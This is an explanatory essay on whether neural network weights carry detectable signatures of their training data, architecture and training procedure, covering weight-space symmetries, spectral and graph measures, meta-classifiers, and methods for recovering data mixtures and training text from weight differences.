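# Whether training data and architecture leave detectable signatures in neural network weights

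## What a signature in the weights would be, and how one could be shown

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The result is a list of numbers, with a few thousand in the smallest networks that researchers study and many billions in a large language model.

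A structural signature in a network's weights is a measurable pattern that differs reliably with the training data, the architecture or the training procedure. Developers often publish a network's weights but not its training data. If the weights carry a signature, someone who has only the weights could work out something about the network's origins, and perhaps about the biases it acquired. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the pattern differs reliably.

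### One small network

A small network might have two inputs, such as the brightness of two pixels, a hidden layer of two units, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by its own two weights and adds the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). Suppose unit A has the weights 3 and 0, unit B has the weights 4 and 5, and the output is twice A's value plus B's value. If both inputs are 1, A yields 3, B yields 9, and the output is 15.

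The weights into the hidden layer form a matrix, W₁, with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The weights out of it form a second matrix, W₂, with the single row (2, 1). In general, such a network computes W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the input, σ is the ReLU rule, and b₁ and b₂ are constants, called biases, that are added to the sums. In this example, the biases are all zero.

The architecture is the fixed design: two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with ReLU and every input connected to every unit. The training data are the pixel pairs and their right answers. The training procedure is everything else somebody chooses, including how to set the starting weights (the initialisation), which rule turns errors into adjustments (the optimiser), what counts as an error (the objective), and how long to train. It also includes the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator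 and so fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) write a network's trained weights as W = 𝒜(S, λ), where 𝒜 is the learning procedure, S is the training set and λ is a list of settings that includes the architecture. The random seed introduces chance variation. To attribute a pattern in W to S, a researcher has to rule out the learning procedure, the settings and the seed as its cause.

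### Why the raw numbers mislead

Comparing the weights of two networks entry by entry, the obvious method, fails even for the toy network. If the two hidden units are swapped, so that B comes first, and each keeps its outgoing weight, the network still gives the same output for every input, including 15 for 1 and 1. But W₁ now has the rows (4, 5) and (3, 0), so every entry has changed. The straight-line distance between the old and new matrices is 7.2, slightly more than the distance from either to a matrix of zeros (7.1).

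A hidden layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (1 × 2 × … × n), which is 2 for the toy network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten units. When a network has several hidden layers, their numbers of orderings multiply. Unterthiner and colleagues worked with very small image networks that had 4,970 weights and three layers of 16 filters each (a filter is the counterpart of a unit in an image network). Each has about 10⁴⁰ equivalent orderings.

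ReLU allows another change that preserves the function. Doubling the weights into unit A, from (3, 0) to (6, 0), and halving the weight out of it, from 2 to 1, again gives an output of 15. Any positive factor works, and each unit can have its own. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) works through both changes for a single hidden layer. It then proves that, for a broad class of ReLU networks, reordering, positive rescaling and combinations of the two are the only suitably regular transformations of the whole weight space that preserve the function. Particular networks can have further equivalents, although *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a sizeable part of the weight space has none.

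So the distance between raw weights is a poor guide to how similarly two networks were trained. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) warn in *Classifying the classifier* that two networks trained alike may lie further apart than two trained differently. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of photographs, changing only the seed. On average, two of the resulting networks gave the same answer for 93.4% of the test images, yet the average cosine distance between their weights was 0.72, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular directions. Putting the units into matching order first might reduce that distance.

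### Spectra and wiring

The alternative is to measure a property that reordering does not change, such as how a weight matrix stretches its inputs. The inputs of length 1 form a circle, which W₁ maps to an ellipse (before ReLU) with half-axes of 6.71 and 2.24. These lengths are the singular values of W₁. To compute them, we multiply the transpose of W₁ by W₁, which gives a matrix with the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not rotate, are 45 and 5, and their square roots are the singular values. The full set of singular values, or of the corresponding eigenvalues, is the matrix's spectrum.

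Each singular value has a pair of singular vectors, one for the input and one for the output. In this example, the stronger input direction is (0.71, 0.71), where both pixels brighten together, and the response to it points along (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly unit B. The weaker input direction is (0.71, −0.71), where one pixel brightens while the other darkens, and the response to it points along (0.95, −0.32), which is mostly unit A. The singular values don't determine these directions, so two matrices can have the same spectrum and respond most strongly to quite different patterns.

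Swapping the hidden units does not change the singular values, 6.71 and 2.24, or the input directions. It only reorders the entries of the output directions. In the first layer, the input directions of two networks can therefore be compared directly, because pixels come in a fixed order. Deeper in the network, both sides of a weight matrix connect to hidden layers, so both the input and output directions depend on how the hidden units are ordered.

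Rescaling, however, changes the singular values. Doubling the weights into unit A moves them to 7.91 and 3.79, although the network still computes the same function. How much this matters depends on how training sets the scale. As Deng and colleagues recount, idealised training with infinitely small steps keeps the difference between a unit's squared incoming and outgoing weights at its initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the two towards balance. The scale of a unit's weights is thus partly a product of the training procedure, which complicates reading the spectrum as a record of the data.

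The other family of measurements treats the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as links of different strength. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe the usual method, which treats biases as properties of the nodes and weights as properties of the links. The toy network has five nodes and five links, if a weight of zero counts as no link. Reordering the units does not change the graph, because a graph does not depend on the order of its nodes. One can then check which units have the strongest connections, whether units form clusters, or whether certain network motifs (small wiring patterns) occur more often than in comparable random networks.

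Rescaling a unit's weights can also change the wiring diagram without changing the function. Almost every link exists in a fully connected layer, so an analyst who wants a sparse diagram has to choose a cut-off and drop the weaker links. With a cut-off of 3.5, the link of strength 3 into unit A disappears. Doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged but raises that link's strength to 6, so it stays in the diagram.

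### Meta-classifiers and what counts as a good score

Researchers need not choose the measure in advance. They can train a meta-classifier, a model that takes the weights of other networks as input and predicts a fact about them, such as which dataset they were trained on. It needs many examples, each a complete trained network with a known history. A collection of such networks is called a model zoo. Eilertsen and colleagues built theirs by training 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets, choosing the optimiser, initialisation and most other settings at random. Schürholt and colleagues released 50,360 networks in 27 zoos, each defined by its dataset, architecture and range of training settings. Most of these networks are small. Han and colleagues observe that the evidence for meta-classifiers and related methods comes mainly from small and medium-sized networks, because the input to such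 a method grows with the network under study. Applying these results to a large language model is therefore extrapolation.

A meta-classifier's accuracy is meaningful only relative to the chance rate, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Guessing is right 20% of the time with five equally common datasets, and half the time with a yes-or-no question, such as whether training used artificially altered copies of the images. An accuracy of 60% is therefore three times the chance rate in the first case but only ten percentage points above it in the second. Unequal classes also change the chance rate. SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, has ten classes, but a program that always names the most common digit scores about 19%, not 10%. Many of the weaker networks of Unterthiner and colleagues seem to have ended up doing this. For predictions of a quantity, researchers often report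 R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than a constant guess, and negative for one that is worse.

A classifier can score far above chance without having learned a general signature. Schürholt and colleagues trained a linear model to identify which of four initialisation methods had been used for networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Chance was about 25%. Working from the raw weights, the model was right 94.3% of the time when the networks shared the same ten random seeds, but only 42.6% of the time when each network had its own seed. The likely reason is that networks with the same seed and initialisation method start from identical weights, so the model could recognise those starting points without learning anything general about the methods. Layer-by-layer summary statistics of the weights, which ignore the order of the units, gave 79.8% with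 shared seeds and 77.6% with separate ones. Because these scores hardly depended on the seeds, they deserve more trust than the 94.3%.

### The comparisons a claim needs

A pattern in the weights of a network trained on photographs of faces could come from the faces, the architecture, the optimiser, or chance.

One check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network of the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard statistics of the day. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could use the model's internal values to sort film reviews into positive and negative with more than trivial accuracy. Those are values inside a running network,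 not weights, but the same check applies to weights. For spectra, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a formula for the untrained case, provided the weights start as a large matrix of independent random numbers. The network's actual starting weights are a safer baseline, because some initialisations aren't random. One of the four in Eilertsen and colleagues' zoo sets all the weights to 0.1, and a matrix of identical entries has exactly one singular value above zero, so its spectrum is far from the Marchenko–Pastur law before any training.

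Another control is to repeat the same training with a different seed. Two networks trained on the same images of faces will differ, so a difference between a network trained on faces and one trained on landscapes is evidence of a signature only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. A study with one network per dataset can't make this comparison.

The most direct way to test for an effect of data is to train the same architecture in the same way on different data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, uses this design. Its models are trained on either a corpus of simple stories or a corpus of computer code, with the same training procedure and evaluation and several seeds for each corpus, and models with random weights serve as a reference. This control is easy to lose in model zoos. Schürholt and colleagues'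 collection, for example, includes sets of small networks that differ only in their seed within each set. The MNIST set uses the tanh activation (a smooth alternative to ReLU), a learning rate of 0.0003 and no weight decay, while the CIFAR-10 set uses the GELU activation, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. A meta-classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly from the effects of these settings, without detecting anything about digits or photographs.

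Eilertsen and colleagues guard against this by drawing the settings at random for every dataset and converting all images to one format, but some of the problem may remain. They discard networks that failed to learn, and failures are more common on the harder datasets and with the cruder initialisations, so the surviving CIFAR-10 networks probably used the better initialisations more often. The datasets also range from 5,000 to 73,257 training images. Smaller datasets give fewer weight adjustments per pass, so a meta-classifier might respond to the amount of training rather than to what the pictures show. These problems don't make the result wrong, but they weaken it as evidence that a meta-classifier identifies the dataset by detecting the content of the data.

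Last, researchers should train a different architecture on the same data. If the signature of the faces appears in one architecture but not the other, it depends on both the data and the architecture, and it will be of limited use on a network whose architecture is unknown. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cautions that performance predictions made from weights can be unreliable for architectures and data on which they haven't been tested.

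### Existence, readability, explanation

Claims about signatures often conflate three things that need separate evidence: that a trace exists, that some method can find it, and that it explains what the network does.

A signature has to be a difference in the weights that holds up across seeds. A difference seen with only one seed is not enough, because changing a few training examples while keeping the seed fixed will almost certainly change the weights slightly. Whether a difference holds up across seeds is an empirical question.

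A signature may be present in the weights and still go undetected, because detection depends on the method. Unterthiner and colleagues tried to predict a network's accuracy from seven statistics computed over all its weights (the mean, the variance and five percentiles). On CIFAR-10, a nearly linear model reached an R² of 0.19, while a model built from decision trees reached 0.91 from the same seven numbers. With only the first result, they might have concluded that the statistics held little information about accuracy. Failing to read something from weights is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, and that evidence gets stronger only as more capable methods also fail.

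Explaining how a network works requires more than finding a trace of its training data in the weights. If a network is trained on images of digits where black counts as zero and the corner pixels are always black, the weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero. Training errors therefore never change them, and without weight decay they stay at their starting values. Someone inspecting the network could easily see from this which part of the picture was always blank. But these weights explain nothing about how the network tells a 3 from an 8, since they could be set to anything without changing its answers on such images. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists this kind of change, along directions that the input data never occupy, among those that leave a network's function intact.

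Showing that a trace in the weights explains a network's behavior requires changing the trace and checking whether the outputs change too. Rescaling the weights is an easy partial test. If it can change a feature of the spectrum without changing any output, that feature cannot by itself produce the outputs. The difference between a trace and an explanation matters for bias. Even if the weights showed that a training set contained few dark-skinned faces, it would take a separate test to find out whether the network makes more mistakes on such faces.

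### Three views

The published conclusions fall into three broad views, although this division is reconstructed from what researchers report, and they seldom debate one another. The first view is that weights contain a record of the training data that a suitable method can read. The second is that trained weights look much the same whatever the data were. The third is that architecture and training procedure shape the weights most, so one can mainly read from them how the network was built and trained.

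## The view that weights keep a readable record of the training data

The simplest argument for this view comes from how training works. At each step, the training program shows the network a few examples, measures its error and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the error would grow fastest. It then moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. In the plainest kind of training, with a fixed step size η, this means that

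W_final = W_start − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N),

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients of the N steps. Each gradient comes from training examples, so the finished weights are the starting weights plus a sum of contributions from the data. Whether anyone can work backwards from that sum is less obvious. Adding up discards the individual terms, and each gradient also depends on the architecture and on where the weights stood at the time. The researchers whose conclusions support this view have mostly argued by demonstration. They build a method that reads something from weights and report how often it is right.

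### Early meta-classifiers

The demonstrations began with small image networks. Eilertsen and colleagues gave 3,000 of their 16,000 networks the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each, and varied the depth, width and filter size of the rest. They then trained two kinds of meta-classifier. The simpler kind, a support vector machine, uses summary statistics such as means and percentiles. The other is a deep network that takes the raw weights as one long list.

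For the networks with the shared architecture, the task was to identify six properties of the training. These properties, with chance rates in parentheses, were the dataset (20%), the use of altered images (50%), the optimiser (33%), the activation function (25%), the initialisation (25%) and the batch size, or number of examples per step (25%). Eilertsen and colleagues plot the scores but do not tabulate them. They describe the deep meta-classifier's accuracy as fairly high for every property except the batch size.

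The simpler method came surprisingly close to the more complex one, especially in identifying the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function, as long as it had separate statistics for each layer and each type of weight. One can also check which statistics it relies on. To identify the dataset, it relied on the extremes of the gradient of the first layer's filters. "Gradient" here apparently means how sharply neighbouring weights in a filter differ, not the training gradient. Eilertsen and colleagues connect it with how strongly the filters pick out edges, and so with the statistics of the training images. When they pooled the weights of all layers before computing the statistics, this connection was lost and performance fell.

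The data do leave a mark on the weights, but it may be a crude one. The researchers enlarged the grey images in MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes) from 28 to 32 pixels a side and copied them into three identical colour channels. They shrank the colour photographs in a third dataset, STL-10, from 96 pixels a side to 32. A network's first layer could therefore carry traces of greyness or blur but nothing specific to digits or clothes.

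Eilertsen and colleagues also tested how much of a network a meta-classifier needs. They trained further meta-classifiers on 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the list, about 5% of an average network, and this time the networks also varied in architecture. The classifiers could still recognise most properties. In a test with fragments of 100 to 20,000 weights, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the fragment's length, so each doubling added about the same amount. The dataset was easier to recognise from the convolutional layers, which apply the filters to the image, than from the fully connected layers after them. From a fragment, the dataset was harder to recognise than the initialisation, which was the easiest property, followed by the activation function and the optimiser.

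Also in 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 networks on each of four image datasets, varying the training settings each time. They trained a predictor of test accuracy on half of each group and tested it on the other half. Given statistics of each layer's weights, the predictor reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the dataset. A predictor given only the training settings reached 0.918 to 0.935, so the weights were the better guide to accuracy. This is strong evidence that weights are readable, but weaker evidence that they record the training data, because the predictor never had to identify which data a network was trained on.

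Both of these studies trained a separate meta-classifier for each property. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) instead sought a general-purpose summary. Its encoder compresses a network's weights into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the weights from that list. A second objective trains the encoder to give similar summaries to altered copies of the same network, including copies with reordered hidden units. Without the reordered copies, the method soon stopped working on networks it had not seen, which is consistent with the problem that reordering poses for any comparison of raw weights.

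The authors then fitted simple linear predictors to the summaries. On the networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, these predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, against 0.79 to 0.83 for layer statistics. They also predicted what fraction of the training set a network had received, with an R² of 0.16 to 0.35, against at most 0.09 for raw weights or layer statistics. Schürholt and colleagues conclude that their summaries contain the "latent footprint" of the training data. This goes beyond their results, because each summary method was trained on networks that shared a single dataset, and the main targets were accuracy and training settings. The experiments therefore could not show whether the summaries can be used to tell one dataset from another.

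### Ten thousand networks from one set of photographs

A later collection comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 networks of one architecture, LeNet-5, with 91,481 weights each. (A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another.) All the images came from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories such as church, golf ball and chain saw. Each network learned to distinguish one category from a random selection of images from the other nine, with 1,000 networks per category. Image format, colour and architecture therefore could not reveal which category a network had learned to recognise.

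The researchers trained six standard methods as meta-classifiers on 70% of the networks and tested whether they could identify the target category of each remaining network. Chance accuracy was 10%. Naive Bayes, which assesses the evidence from each weight separately and then combines the results, was right 72% of the time. XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, reached 69%, and a random forest reached 49%. A support vector machine reached 25%, a deep network 19%, and logistic regression 10%.

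Kurtenbach and Shamir attribute the success of naive Bayes to the weights being independent of one another, as the method assumes. This is doubtful for a trained network, in which the layers adjust to each other. The ten groups may instead differ mainly in how widely the values of each weight scatter, which would explain the scores at least as well. Logistic regression would then fail because it can use a weight only if its average value differs between groups. Naive Bayes would succeed because, in its usual form for continuous data, it can also use differences in scatter.

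Scatter could in turn reflect how much a network had learned. Only 9–10% of the training images showed the target, so a network that always output "no" would be right about 90% of the time, and the average accuracy was only 91.5%. The average tench network identified 59% of the pictures of tench (a fish), while the average chain-saw network identified 7% of the chain saws. Naive Bayes may therefore have distinguished the categories by how hard they were to learn rather than by what they look like. Difficulty is a property of the training data, but it would reveal little about their content. Comparing categories of equal difficulty would help decide between the two explanations.

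### Recovering the mix of the training data

Research on large models uses a situation that the early studies did not consider. Developers often publish the weights of a base model and of the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference. This removes W_start, the largest unknown in the equation above, and leaves only the sum of the gradients.

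*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each domain, or kind of data. An analyst needs both sets of weights and a small set of sample texts from the same source as the fine-tuning data, each labelled with its domain. The samples need not have been used in training.

The method first fills in the missing path between the two models. It computes a series of intermediate models,

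θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_base + α_t θ_tuned,

where θ stands for all the weights of a model and α_t rises in 15 even steps between 0 and 1. These intermediate models never existed during training. They lie on a straight line between the start and the end, whereas real training wanders.

At each of the 15 points, the method then computes the gradient g that every sample text would produce and measures how far a training step on that text would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights:

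score = ⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖, with v = θ_tuned − θ_t.

A text's score is the projection of its gradient step onto the fine-tuning direction, or how far training on that text would push the weights the way fine-tuning moved them. Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). A sports story that would push the weights by (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A business story that would push them by (1, −0.5) scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Texts like the ones that dominated the fine-tuning should tend to score higher, because their gradients make up more of the total weight change.

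Next, the method rescales the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each domain. For two domains, this gives a 2 × 15 grid of numbers, which Huang and colleagues call a geometric footprint. There are two ways to turn it into proportions.

The first method requires no training. It averages each domain's scores over the 15 points and applies a softmax, a formula that converts numbers into shares that add up to 1. The softmax divides each average score by a constant called the temperature, raises e to that power, and divides each result by the total. With average scores of 0.8 for sports and 0.3 for business and a temperature of 0.5, the results are e^1.6 = 4.95 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the estimated shares are 4.95/6.77 = 0.73 and 1.82/6.77 = 0.27. If the true shares were 0.8 and 0.2, each estimate would be off by 0.07, compared with 0.3 for a guess of equal shares.

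This readout depends on a chosen temperature, although Huang and colleagues call it parameter-free. The same scores give sports a share of 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.25.

For the second readout, the analyst fine-tunes the base model many times on mixtures of known proportions, computes the footprint of each resulting model, and trains a small network to predict the proportions from the footprint. The network uses the whole grid, so it can give some stages of the path more influence than others.

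Huang and colleagues tested both readouts on BERT and GPT-2-small, two language models from 2018 and 2019 with somewhat over 100 million weights each. For each model and each of four text datasets, they drew 40 mixtures and fine-tuned on 5,000 examples per mixture. The trained readout learned from 32 of the 40 results at a time and predicted the remaining eight. The main competing method was membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training set. To apply it, they measured how much better the fine-tuned model handles each sample than the base model does, then counted the apparent members in each domain. The table gives the average error per domain share over all four datasets, with straight-line interpolation.

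| Method | BERT | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all domains | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Untrained readout | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Trained readout | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| Trained readout, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The trained readout has the lowest average error on both models, and on BERT its error is less than a third of the error from assuming equal shares. This is the best evidence so far that a weight difference contains usable information about the make-up of the data.

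Huang and colleagues nevertheless claim more than their results support. They write that the untrained readout beats every baseline, but on BERT it does worse than membership inference on average (0.086 against 0.063) and on each of the four datasets. They also report that their best variants improve on the strongest baseline by 35% for BERT and 30% for GPT-2-small, but the figures in their table give about 27% and 26%. The results are also more mixed than the averages suggest, as the trained readout with straight-line interpolation beats membership inference in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset and loses in the other four.

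A further test on GPT-2-small and the news dataset AG News varied the length of fine-tuning. The trained readout was much better than equal shares at every length. The untrained one was slightly better than equal shares after 9 passes through the data (0.175 against 0.179) and slightly worse after 12 and 18 (0.183 and 0.193), although the text describes it as better at every stage.

The last row of the table comes from a version of the method that used models saved during the actual fine-tuning, yet its errors are larger than those from the invented straight-line path. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in real training, which the straight line smooths out. The result also suggests that the method does not recover the history of the training in any detail. On a straight line, v points the same way at all 15 points, so every score measures agreement with the same weight difference.

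Huang and colleagues motivate their work with the undisclosed mix of web text, code and scientific papers used to train large models, but the domains in their experiments are the class labels of a single dataset, such as the four topics of AG News or the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. This is probably an easier problem. If 70% of the examples used to fine-tune a news classifier are about sport, the training directly favours the answer "sport", and that preference is likely to leave a mark in the model's last layer. A different proportion of code in a general text corpus may not leave such a direct mark. Huang and colleagues list dozens of domains and the multi-stage training of modern language models as open problems.

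The method compares the weights with candidates that the analyst supplies. Softmax shares always add up to 1, so if the fine-tuning data included a domain missing from the samples, the method would divide that domain's share among the others without flagging the omission.

### Finding text that would do the same job

A more ambitious aim is to recover the training text itself. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) pursue a version of this aim, again by matching gradients to the weight difference. Other researchers have adjusted images smoothly until their gradients fit, but text cannot be adjusted this way because it consists of separate words. Morris and colleagues therefore search a large pool of public text for passages that could stand in for the originals.

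Their program first has the fine-tuned model label every passage in the pool. It then computes each passage's gradient at several points on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned models, using only the last layer to reduce computation. Next, it selects passages one at a time so that their total gradient points along the difference between the two models' weights. Picking the passages that individually matched best gave an accuracy of 48% on AG News, lower than picking at random from the pool, probably because the best matches resemble each other.

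Morris and colleagues judged a selection by retraining the base model on it and comparing the result with the original fine-tuned model. The table shows the results on three classification tasks for GPT-2-medium, using 1,000 passages selected from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
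| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labelled the random passages too, so the gain in the second column comes from the selection, which depends on the weight difference. The weights must therefore contain information about what kind of text the training used. The labels also contribute, since random passages with the model's labels reach 65.6% on AG News, where guessing would give 25%. Anyone who can run the fine-tuned model can get such labels without looking at its weights.

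The selected passages serve much the same purpose as the training data but don't closely resemble it. For AG News, selection lowered the distance between the meanings of the two sets of texts from 1.11 to 1.07, while replacing the entire selection with real training examples lowered it to 0.685. Selection therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The contrast is sharper in a second experiment, with two Llama models that Morris and colleagues had fine-tuned on web documents. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the 3-billion-weight model, selection reduced perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, close to the original model's 2.01. Yet the selected passages were barely closer to the true training text than random ones were (a distance of 1.329 versus 1.331), and their vocabulary overlap with it was the same to within 0.1 percentage points.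 Morris and colleagues take this to mean that the pool was already very similar to the training text. On the 1-billion-weight model, choosing the passages that were easiest to predict gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost as low as the full method's 2.61.

The choice of pool makes a large difference. For AG News, a pool of film reviews gave an accuracy of 36.3%, Wikipedia passages 79.2%, and AG News itself 81.8%. When the pool contained some of the real training texts, results improved as their share rose, which Morris and colleagues read as a sign that an attacker might find leaked training data this way. Knowing the optimiser seems to matter less. In a test with three optimisers, selected text gave a lower perplexity (1.97 to 2.73) than random text (3.39 to 3.75) for every combination of the original model's optimiser and the copy's.

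### Pairing weights with datasets

In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) assume that weights contain information about the data, but add that this signal competes with noise from the training process, differences in settings and the symmetries of the weight space. They say that a method that only learns to compress and rebuild weights, like one of those in *Hyper-Representations*, will not necessarily place two networks trained on similar data close together.

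They supply the missing order during training. One encoder turns a network's weights into a series of codes, one for each chunk of weights, and a second encoder turns a few examples from a dataset into a code of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders to make a network's codes more similar to the code of its own dataset than to the codes of other datasets. The name refers to CLIP, which matches images with captions in the same way. Here, trained networks take the place of images and datasets take the place of captions.

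Asefaw and colleagues report that networks in the resulting space group by training data, that a few examples from a dataset are enough to find suitable networks for it, and that the system can generate weights for datasets it was not trained on. If so, the data signal is strong enough to organise a whole collection of networks when a method is designed to find it. But the need for such a method suggests that the dataset is not the most prominent feature of the weights, because if it were, plain compression might be expected to reveal it.

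The newer paper also states that the dataset signal is spread evenly over all parts of a network, and reports a check that supports this. Eilertsen and colleagues had found the signal mainly in the convolutional layers. The two results may not conflict, because the newer method pulls the code of every chunk of weights towards the dataset, which could even out differences between layers.

WeightCLIP mostly works from data to weights. Asefaw and colleagues cite ProbeX, a 2025 method, for the opposite direction. ProbeX matches weights with written descriptions, so users can search for a model by what it was trained to recognise.

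### Reading one's own relatives

The main objection to this work is that the methods were tested on networks closely related to those they learned from. Eilertsen and colleagues drew their training and test networks from the same random procedure. Kurtenbach and Shamir got their 72% score on networks with the same architecture, training procedure and photographs as those their meta-classifier had learned from. The trained readout in WARP learned from 32 fine-tuned versions of a base model and was tested on eight more of the same kind. Such scores show that a record is readable to someone who has dozens or thousands of closely related networks, but a person who has downloaded a single model from the internet may not have them.

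Near-duplicate networks can also inflate a predictor's score. Unterthiner and colleagues examined an earlier collection in which every combination of settings appeared three times, with different seeds. The predictors' target, the gap between training and test accuracy, varied about a hundred times less within a triplet than across networks in general. A predictor trained on one member of a triplet could therefore do well on the others by matching them to it. To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues used each combination of settings only once. Shared seeds carry a similar risk, and Schürholt and colleagues report that giving networks different random seeds made their properties harder to predict.

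These researchers have several answers to the objection, though few discuss it at length. Eilertsen and colleagues concede that they studied only small, plain image networks, but their meta-classifiers for weight fragments worked across varying architectures. Unterthiner and colleagues found that their accuracy predictors still ranked networks fairly well when those networks were trained on other datasets. Asefaw and colleagues tested their system on held-out datasets, although they intend it for a known family of architectures.

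Huang and colleagues probably have the best answer, though they present it as a feature of their method rather than a defence. If the base model is public, an analyst can produce the relatives. The trained readout needs a few dozen short fine-tuning runs, which can require little compute because nobody will use the resulting models. The untrained readout and the selection method of Morris and colleagues need no relatives, only the two sets of weights and a suitable pool of text.

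This answer depends on having the base model, and it does not carry over to the data used to train the base model. That model's starting weights were random and are usually unpublished, so there is usually no weight difference to compute. Producing related models would mean repeating the original training many times. The amount of data is also an obstacle, since Morris and colleagues observe that a language model can easily memorise a small fine-tuning set but may lack the capacity to memorise everything from its first training.

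## The view that trained weights look much the same whatever the data

There is good reason to expect networks trained on different images to have similar weights. Photographs of almost anything consist of edges, textures and smooth patches. A network needs to detect these whether it is recognising dogs, cars or tumours, so training may produce the same detectors each time. The weights would then reflect what images have in common and reveal little about the particular training dataset.

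Much of the evidence for this view comes from published networks that the researchers studying them did not train. The researchers pool the weights of hundreds of these networks and measure how much groups of them differ. The networks are larger and more varied than those in most model zoos, but nobody designed the collections as controlled experiments.

### More than a billion small filters

A 3×3 convolution filter is a grid of nine weights that a network slides across an image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. If every row of the filter is (−1, 0, 1), the sum is 0 on an evenly lit patch and 3 where the right-hand column of pixels has brightness 1 and the others have 0, so this filter detects vertical edges. Deeper layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, known as channels. An ordinary layer has one filter for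 every pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 64 of each has 4,096 filters.

For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 such filters from 647 published networks. The networks perform 11 tasks, and their 71 training datasets fall into 16 visual categories, such as faces, astronomy and medical scans. They divided each filter by its largest absolute weight so that differences in overall scale would not affect the comparison. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation between filters, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Every filter is the average filter plus a weighted sum of nine such patterns, and the first few account for most of the variation.

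This method avoids the two problems with raw weights because pooling the filters discards the order of the units, and dividing by the largest weight cancels any positive rescaling of a unit.

The nine multipliers in a filter's weighted sum are its coefficients. To compare two groups of networks, Gavrikov and Keuper made a histogram of each coefficient in each group, with 70 bins. If P_i and Q_i are the two histograms for component i, and a_i is the share of the variation that this component accounts for, the shift between the groups is

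D = Σ_i a_i Σ_x (P_i(x) − Q_i(x)) ln(P_i(x) / Q_i(x)),

where x runs over the bins. Identical histograms give 0. With a single component and only two bins, a 50–50 split compared with a 60–40 split gives 0.04, and compared with a 90–10 split it gives 0.88.

Retraining with a new seed shifted the histograms by less than 0.00053 for ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, and by less than 0.026 for MobileNetV2. The mean shift over all pairs of networks in the collection was much larger, at 0.90 on the first component, 0.58 on the second, 0.69 on the third and 0.78 on the sixth.

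Individual networks therefore differ a great deal, but grouping them by training data explains little of the difference. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the shifts between groups as similar across most visual categories and datasets, though they show the shifts only in heatmaps, not in a table. Networks for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation also resemble one another, partly because many networks for the last three tasks contain a classification network. The clearest exception is the discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, whose filters look almost random. Filters also differ more the farther apart their layers are, and those in the last tenth of a network are the most distinctive.

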